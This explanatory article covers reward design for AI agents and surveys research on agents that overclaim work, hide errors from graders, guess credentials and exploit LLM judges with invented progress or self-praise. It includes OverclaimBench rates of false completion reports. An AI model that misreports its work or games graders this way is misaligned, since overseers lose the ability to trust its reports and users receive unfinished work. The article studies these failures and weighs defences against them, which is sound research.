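# Rewarding AI agents for verified results rather than polished reports

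## How an agent's work is turned into a reward

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a code runner. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a test program or another model, and it often has little evidence beyond the agent's own account of its work. A convincing account can therefore receive as much reward as finished work, and sometimes more. The proposed remedies mostly change what the grader can inspect, or have it reward the agent for reporting failure honestly as well as for succeeding.

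### What one run leaves behind

Suppose someone asks an agent to review the 40 files of a software project and report any defects. The agent lists the directory, opens 25 files, finds three problems and stops. It then writes a tidy two-page report that includes the sentence "I reviewed all 40 files." In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review tasks of this kind and found that similar runs were common.

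The run leaves three things behind. In the final report, the agent tells the user what it did and found. The trace records the agent's actions in order and what the tools returned, here 25 opened files and their contents. The end state is the condition of the files, databases and settings when the agent stops. AI company Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

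The record needed to expose a false report depends on the task. For the flight, a database query is enough. For the file review, the end state is nearly useless because reading files doesn't change them. Apart from one new document, the project looks the same whether the agent read 25 files or 40. Only the trace records the difference, so Smyth and colleagues used that. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in what the tools returned. A filename or a command was not enough. Assembling the trace took some effort because agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, whose records the software stores separately.

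Anthropic's guide advises engineers to generally grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. This is sensible for a booking or a bug fix, but in a review, the steps are a large part of what the user asked for.

### Where the score comes from

Developers get their scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists such "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers then train the language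 model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also outlines a variant in which a language model judges the responses instead of people.

The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. The program might run unit tests, which are small programs that test whether code behaves as it should, or compare the agent's answer to a math problem with the known answer.

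These graders have access to quite different parts of the 40-file run. A person usually gets the report, because reading traces is slow and, as Anthropic concedes in its guide, does not scale. Someone comparing two reviews might spot-check a few of the listed defects, but would probably not notice that the agent never opened 15 files.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Because it learns from people's choices, it also learns whatever swayed those people, such as the authoritative tone and formatting that Wang and colleagues mention. Developers could add the trace to its input, but that would help only so much if the people who compared the responses had judged them by the report.

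Unit tests check the end state of an agent's work. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives agents real bug reports and then runs the project's tests. A solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. The agent's final report doesn't affect the score. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, requires scoring code to operate on bytes, fields, world state or executable behaviour wherever the deliverable can be reduced to them. A written review of 40 files can't easily be reduced to any of these.

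When a language model acts as the judge, its verdict depends on what the developers put in its prompt. The judge in *ToolSmith* (2026), a study of search agents, receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's report, and decides whether the answer appears anywhere in the report. One of the judge prompts in *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains the task and the entire trace. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) gives its judge the final output, a rubric (a list of criteria) and a summary of the calls the agent made, so that the judge does not reward actions the agent described but never performed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that can use tools and open the workspace. A verifier is a grader that checks claims against the trace or the end state instead of trusting the report.

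Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, give a fully specified example of a report becoming a number. They trained a research agent, which searches a document collection and writes a long report with citations. For each criterion in the rubric, a judging model receives the question, the report and that one criterion, with supporting documents where the criterion is factual, and gives a mark from 0 to 4. The weighted average of the marks makes up half of the reward:

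$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

Part of this sum is computed from the trace. The citation term checks the evidence by comparing claims in the report with the passages that the search tools returned. The search term is cruder, since it only counts tool calls, up to a maximum of six. Zhu and colleagues built it to encourage searching, and it may do that well enough. But if it were applied to the file review, an agent that opened 25 of the 40 files one by one would receive the full 0.1, the same as an agent that opened all 40.

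### One score for the whole run

Training changes the policy, the agent's learned tendency to act in certain ways. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times (Zhu and colleagues used eight attempts per question) and the grader scores each attempt. GRPO then compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's spread $\sigma$, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

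$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The result is the run's advantage, which applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent generated in that run. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the agent attempts the 40-file review eight times, and four runs score 1 while four score 0. The runs that scored 1 get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. If the run that stopped after 25 files scored 1, every part of it gets the same +1, including the searches that found the three defects, the decision to stop early, and the false statement "I reviewed all 40 files."

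*TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same problem for actions such as clicks and edits: GRPO reinforces harmful or redundant steps when the agent later recovers and succeeds, and penalizes useful exploration when the run fails. Its experiments suggest that this hurts performance. A judging model labelled each step by its role, and harmful or redundant steps received less credit, even in successful runs. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, one model's success rate rose from 79.6% under plain GRPO to 87.5%, and catching bad steps in successful runs contributed most to the gains. When the judge did not reason before labelling, the rate fell to 76.8%, below plain GRPO, so the benefit of finer credit depends largely on the quality of the labels. The experiments did not score sentences in a final report, but GRPO treats those tokens in the same way.

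A false sentence in a winning review does not necessarily become more likely, because advantages within a group sum to zero. If the sentence appears in two of the four winning reviews and two of the four losing ones, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. If it appears in three winners and one loser, the net push is about +2 and the sentence becomes more likely. Smyth and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that a single score at the end does not inherently favour false claims but plausibly does so where reports that look successful earn reward despite incomplete work.

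Dividing by $\sigma$ can also magnify a small bias in the grader. Suppose the eight runs are equally good, but half of the reports contain the false sentence, which adds only 0.05 to their scores. The advantages are still +1 and −1, so when nothing else separates the runs, a slight bias affects training as strongly as a large one would. If all eight runs receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the outcome, a limitation that *My FAULT* (2026) points out. So if the grader cannot distinguish 25 opened files from 40, training does not encourage the agent to open the other 15.

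Smyth and colleagues distinguish what evidence the grader can inspect from how finely it divides the credit, two design choices that are easy to confuse. A grader can read the whole trace and still return one number. For false claims about the work, the choice of evidence has to come first, because no way of dividing the credit helps if nothing in the grader's input shows that the agent never opened 15 files.

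### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited early case, in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

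The problem persists in language models. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers, Anthropic found that a small fraction of tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, which gave the model an incentive to guess common credentials. On new test tasks with a login screen, the model tried to guess the credentials every time, as did Anthropic's other production models. An audit then concluded that around half of the computer-use training environments encouraged hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training runs until it could improve them.

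Under a stricter definition, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) puts in measurable form, reward hacking has occurred between two points in training if the share of answers the checker accepts rose while the share that are correct fell. In one of the paper's experiments, this happened over the whole recorded interval. In another, both shares rose throughout, although the model was producing some hacks from the start. Training can therefore improve a policy on balance even while the policy produces some hacks. The strict definition is suited to comparing two stages of training, but the looser one is more useful for a single run. The 25-file review fits the looser definition if the grader gives credit for 40 files.

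### What counts as an overclaim

The false sentence in the review is an overclaim, a statement in the final report that the agent did work which the trace shows it did not do. If the agent had listed the three defects it found without mentioning the unopened files, that would be an omission. If it had written "I opened 25 of the 40 files", that would be an admission. These labels don't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its findings, so an agent that found every defect in its 25 files could still overclaim.

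Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaims from hallucinations and sycophancy by what the statement is checked against. A hallucination, such as an invented court case, conflicts with the input or with facts about the world, whereas an overclaim conflicts with the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context. Sycophancy means echoing a view the user has expressed, but a user who asks for a review has expressed no view on how many files the agent opened.

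Cheating on a task is also different from overclaiming. An agent that copies a leaked solution and tells the user so has cheated but not overclaimed. The 25-file agent did honest work on 25 files and then misdescribed it. Anthropic's system card describes separate automated classifiers for rewarded cheating and for final reports that contradict what the model did. In practice, the two problems often occur together. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), describes agents that cheat on very hard tasks and do not make this clear in their write-ups. Greenblatt calls the wider pattern apparent-success-seeking, a fairly general tendency to look successful, possibly at the expense of being successful. The essay rests mainly on personal experience with two Claude models, and Greenblatt calls the diagnosis speculative. Greenblatt suspects the cause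 is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

In the file review, the agent has an incentive to write the false sentence because it takes only five words, while opening the remaining files would take up to 15 more steps. As tasks grow longer or more tedious, doing the work takes more effort, but falsely reporting it as done does not. What must a reward depend on for doing the work to earn more reward than describing it well?

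## Why a grader that sees only part of the work rewards appearances

A reward can favour finished work over unfinished work only when the grader can tell them apart. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback under this limit. The model can be used to calculate when an agent gets more reward for hiding a failure than for reporting it. It also shows that a more suspicious grader can make the agent behave worse.

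### What training maximises

In the model, a run is a sequence of states $\vec s = s_0, \dots, s_T$. A state covers everything that matters about the computer at one moment, such as which packages it has and what went wrong. The true return $G(\vec s)$ is the sum of the rewards $R(s)$ for each state in the run (the general version discounts later rewards, but the examples below do not). The true value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $G$ over the runs it produces, weighted by how often each occurs.

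The grader never sees the states. The grader sees observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, for instance a log file, and several different runs can leave the same log. From the log, the grader forms a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each run that might have happened. The return as it looks to the grader is the average of the true return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s')$$

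So this grader has the right values, and its only limitation is missing information. Given two logs, it prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first log's apparent return minus the second's, $\beta$ measures how consistently the grader chooses, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

A standard training algorithm treats these choices as comparisons of the runs themselves. Because $\sigma$ is invertible, the algorithm can infer the difference in apparent return between any two runs from how often each is chosen over the other. With enough comparisons, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training then maximizes the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of $J(\pi)$.

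If the grader knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about probabilities, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ for every policy, because overestimates of some runs would cancel underestimates of others. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The grader would have to update its belief throughout training, reading every clean log with more suspicion as the agent learned to hide failures. In the main model, the grader's belief stays fixed while the policy changes.

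### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A grader can score a run too high or too low. The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Averaging each error over a policy's runs gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best one:

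- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better while misleading the grader more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower $J$. It informs the grader better, but at too high a price.

Overjustification can harm a project by taking time away from the work. Suppose a doctoral student meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much work there was, the advisor is better informed, but the project suffers because they have no time left to discuss the next steps.

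Theorem 4.5 of the paper links these definitions to training. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is nonzero for any run, so $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

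$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the trained policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

This argument doesn't use the belief $B$, so it holds for any score on the same scale as the true return, including one from a judging model that scores work in unusual ways. Because the theorem is so general, it doesn't establish how large the harm is. A policy could satisfy the definition of deceptive inflation and be only slightly worse than the best one. Estimating the size of the harm requires looking at particular cases.

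### When hiding an error pays

In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can now try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If it hides a failure this way, the user loses a further $r$.

The log records a successful installation either way. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability the grader assigns to a hidden failure given such a log.

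A visible failure has a return of $1 - 5 = -4$. A log that mentions only the drivers has an apparent return of $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. Hiding therefore pays whenever the second number is higher than the first, which gives the threshold

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so the agent benefits from hiding failures unless the grader is at least 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The threshold falls as the grader penalizes concealment more, so at $r = 20$ a suspicion of 20% is enough to deter hiding. The chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, because a successful installation looks the same under both commands.

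The table gives the averages for $r = 1$ and an installation that succeeds half the time.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value $J$ | Apparent value if $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$ | Apparent value if $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training picks the command that discards errors under the less suspicious grader, which overrates that command by 1.5, and the honest command under the more suspicious one. Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation by fitting a reward model to a synthetic grader's choices and computing the best policy for it. The policy switched commands at the threshold the formula predicts.

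Making the grader more suspicious helps only if the installation is worth trying. Suppose it succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1, while attempting the installation with normal logging averages −2.5. But a grader with $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ sees the short log and suspects a hidden failure, so stopping has an apparent value of −4.4. The agent therefore scores higher through overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail, with normal logging, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

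If the grader is made less suspicious, the agent goes back to hiding errors. When the chance of success is between zero and one third, no value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ leads training to the right choice. An attempt with errors discarded produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so on average it always looks better than stopping.

### When silence looks like success

In a second example, an empty log has the opposite meaning. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can try to add NumPy, a numerical library. By default, the installer prints only errors, so it prints nothing if the installation succeeds. A "verbose" option prints a long record of the installation, which the user would rather not read. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the grader assigns probability $p_{\text{default}}$ to the agent having installed it quietly and the remaining probability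 to the agent never having tried.

Let success be worth 5, failure −1 and the unwanted output −1, with an even chance of success. A quiet attempt then has a true value of 2, a verbose attempt 1.5, and no attempt 0. To the grader, though, no attempt looks like $5\,p_{\text{default}}$, since it leaves the same log as a quiet success. The general threshold, for a chance of success $p$ and an output penalty $r$, is

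$$p_{\text{default}} > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

Above this threshold, training teaches the agent to skip the installation, and below it, to use the verbose option and overwhelm the user with proof. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.3. The simulations mostly matched this formula, except in four settings where the agent still used verbose output although the theory predicted skipping.

The user wants the quiet attempt, but it isn't the agent's best option at any level of trust, because doing nothing leaves the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible error. The 40-file review in the first section is similar. If a grader takes the absence of complaints about the last 15 files as a sign that they were fine, an agent that never opened them gets credit for them.

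### Telling the algorithm what the grader missed

Part of the problem is that the training algorithm wrongly assumes the grader saw everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much it would help to give the algorithm the grader's exact belief $B$. The algorithm could then search for return functions that explain the grader's observed choices given that belief.

They prove that every such function equals the true return plus a constant plus an element of a set they call the ambiguity, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$. Each element is a change in the returns of different runs that could result from changing the rewards of individual states. The change averages to zero under the grader's belief for every possible observation, so the grader's choices don't reveal it. If zero is the only element, the choices determine the true return up to a constant, even though the grader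 sees only part of the work.

This happens with NumPy, which the corrected algorithm learned to install quietly for both a trusting grader ($p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$) and a suspicious one ($0.1$). The correction can fail in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. The grader's choices therefore reveal only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function can fit those choices perfectly while assigning a very high value to success with errors discarded and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success. An agent trained on that function would learn to hide errors, even though the model of the grader is correct.

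In the four settings that Lang and colleagues simulated, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. The exception was CUDA with an even chance of success and $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$, where both versions discarded the errors. The other CUDA setting also had the ambiguity, and they attributed the good result there to luck.

The correction is also hard to carry out. It requires knowing the grader's subjective probabilities, which differ from person to person, and nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer. When the ambiguity is zero, at least, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. Another approach is to change what the grader observes, for example by using verifiers that read the end state or the trace.

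### When the agent writes what the grader reads

The model of Lang and colleagues leaves out false reports by the agent, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. They mention an example of such a report, in which an AI system that manages someone's money says the investments are growing when they are not, but their model doesn't cover it. In this model, the CUDA agent can suppress an error message, but it can't write "CUDA installed successfully" and have the grader rely on that.

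It isn't hard to extend the model, at least roughly, by counting the final report as part of the state and letting the grader read it. Suppose a full review of 40 files is worth 10, an honest review of 25 is worth 6, and a review of 25 that claims to cover all 40 is worth $6 - r$. The grader reads "I reviewed all 40 files" and believes it with probability $q$. The report then has an apparent return of $10q + (6 - r)(1 - q)$, while an admission that the agent opened only 25 gets 6. The overclaim pays when

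$$q > \frac{r}{4 + r}$$

If the false claim does 1 unit of harm to the user, making it breaks even when the grader has about a 20% chance of believing it. If it does 4 units of harm, the grader has to believe it at least half the time.

Changing $q$ gives the agent no reason to open the other 15 files, except to find defects it can list, because an agent that opened all 40 and wrote the same report would get the same score. If the grader is suspicious enough to prefer the admission, the agent that did all the work has a reason to pad its report with excerpts from every file, which is another case of overjustification.

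The extension does not specify how readily graders believe what agents write. A person's readiness might depend on past experience with the agent, while a judging model's can be measured.

### Judges that have the evidence and believe the narration

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether including the trace in the judge's prompt removes the problem, using agents that carry out tasks on websites. The judges received the agent's actions, a screenshot for each step and the reasoning the agent wrote along the way, and decided whether the run had succeeded.

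In a preliminary experiment, two agents built on the same model attempted the same 50 tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and describe any problem as minor. Their real success rates were nearly identical, but one judge overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 percentage points and another by 22.9. The instructions might also have changed how the agents did the tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reports' wording.

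The main experiment used 800 recorded runs on 659 tasks. A language model rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step, while every action and screenshot stayed the same, so a change in the grader's verdict could come only from the text. Some rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more competent or more careful. Others changed the content by inventing progress, blaming imaginary faults in the website or quietly redefining the task.

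In one run, the user wanted a hotel package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly failed the run. The rewritten reasoning included a claim that the agent had selected March 30. The judge then passed the run, although the click on March 31 was still in the record.

Across the experiment's nine judging models, invented progress was the most effective strategy on average. For GPT-4o, it raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge marks as successful, from about 29% to about 56%. GPT-4o reversed 42% of its correct failure verdicts. Confident style alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding reasoning had a smaller effect. Replacing the screenshots with written descriptions reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 17.5, so misreading the screenshots explains only some of the increase.

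Judges' accuracy on the original runs was a bad guide to how well they would resist invented progress. On those runs, o4-mini and GLM-4.1V had almost the same F1 score, a common summary of accuracy (0.87 and 0.86). Invented progress raised o4-mini's false positive rate by 7.5 points and GLM-4.1V's by somewhere between 20 and 30. A developer who picked a judge by its score on the original runs could easily end up with the one more susceptible to invented progress.

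*Gaming the Judge* also tests several defences. The simplest is a warning in the judge's prompt to rely on actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. It reduced the rise in false positives from 7.5 percentage points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 36 to 32 for the smaller Pixtral-12B. A rubric of key points that the run had to satisfy helped some judges, but less consistently. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 made little difference when the agent invented progress. GPT-4o's false positive rate still rose by about 84% of its original level with 32 verdicts, compared with 93% with 4.

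These defences lower recall, the share of successful runs that the judge recognises as successful. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, cut the rate of reversed verdicts by up to 30–40% in relative terms but lowered recall by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even on honest runs, o4-mini's recall was about 13 points lower without the agent's reasoning, probably because a bare list of clicks is hard to interpret. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the defences mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress. Similarly, raising $p_{\text{hide}}$ in Lang and colleagues' sceptical grader deterred concealment but also penalised an agent that had rightly stopped.

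The experiment supports only limited conclusions about final reports, because the rewritten text was step-by-step reasoning, a separate model wrote it with instructions to mislead, and no agent learned to do this through training. Still, it weakens the idea that access to the record is sufficient, since the judges often accepted the claim even though they had evidence that contradicted it.

A finished document can mislead a judge in a similar way. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source spreadsheet shows 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists. A model that judges the report as a whole may also pass it, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

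### Policies that learn the judge's tastes

A judge's weakness matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because training repeats whatever earned a high score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list length, flattery and self-certification among the features that judging models are known to favour. In ordinary training runs these preferences overlap, and the true quality of an answer is unknown. The researchers therefore planted preferences of their own. A first judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature:

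$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The feature that earned the bonus was a particular set of words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a certain layout. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained separately for each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the blessings on general instructions and the layout on health questions. The model perhaps produced these too rarely at the start for training to reinforce them.

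The bonus for self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model worse than it was before training. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On health questions, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Yet on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that this evaluator has some of the same preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

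The model began to exploit the blessings on health questions after about 68 training steps, but self-praise only after 460 to 478. Within each dataset, exploitation started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Such a feature is rewarded along with the good answers, so it is already common when the model begins to rely on it. This pattern is tentative because there were only three runs per dataset. If it holds for agents, a judge that gives credit for claims of completion in final reports could be exploited early, since agents that finish a task usually say so from the start of training.

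Some evidence suggests that models make such claims to please a judge. *Gaming the Judge* cites earlier work in which models gamed the reward with strings like "all instructions are followed."

The planted preferences were deliberately simple. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that judges already have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Three more capable models then assessed the same answers against the same rubrics, but their assessments were not used in training.

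Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the policy had newly earned credit for were rejected by all three reference models. Under the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the new credit was for things the answers didn't do. Under the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

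Both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that included only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or never stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The first two kinds could easily occur in grading a file review, where a judge might accept 25 files as "all files", or infer from a thorough-looking report that the agent had opened the rest.

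A stronger judge solves only part of the problem, because a policy can also exploit the rubric. On medical questions, the reference models preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They were also longer and contained more false claims. Judging models tend to favour longer answers, so length bias probably doesn't explain their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones.

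Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they examined rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. The evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The policies also answered questions without using tools, so the results don't settle whether the same process makes agents misreport their work. Settling that would require experiments on agents.

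Two recent proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the policy can't adapt to a fixed list, and reports the best results from dropping 30–50% of the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Both change the criteria but give the judge no new evidence, so a judge that sees only the report still couldn't tell whether the agent opened all 40 files.

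## How often agents report work they did not do

The agent that opened 25 of 40 files and claimed to have opened all 40 is a simplified version of runs that Smyth and colleagues recorded with OverclaimBench. They described this set of tests in September 2026 but kept it private so that future models can't train on it. They wanted to know how often agents leave long but feasible work unfinished, and what the agents then tell the user. Other researchers have studied tasks that no agent could finish, tasks that agents got wrong, and complaints from developers. The resulting rates range from 3% to over 95%, partly because the studies divide by different totals.

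### Reviews that agents could have finished

In each of OverclaimBench's five scenarios, the agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), check mathematical proofs before sign-off (240), and plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519). Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each collection fits into every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to report that.

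Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program checked the trace to see which files the agent had touched, counting a file as touched if the trace contained even one line unique to it. A judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and labelled the report an overclaim, an omission or an admission. This task was easier than the one given to the judges in *Gaming the Judge*, because the program had already established what happened and the judge only had to interpret the report. When Smyth and colleagues repeated the judgment eight times for each incomplete run, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission.

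Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They overclaimed in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misleading, or about 55% of all reviews.

The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs (40 for Gemini) fell into each category.

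| Model | Every file touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
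| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but in 54 runs it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Claude Opus 5 never did that, but it overclaimed in 36 runs. More thorough agents weren't necessarily more candid. GPT-5.6-sol touched every file almost twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna, but when it didn't, it was about as likely to mislead.

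Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Omissions can be subtler, because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and admitted that the main gap in its review was 113 proofs it hadn't read.

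These numbers probably understate how often agents make false reports in general, because the rule for counting a file as touched is lenient. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and read 57% of the lines, but wrote that it had read all 240. OverclaimBench doesn't count this as an overclaim.

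### What the reports left out

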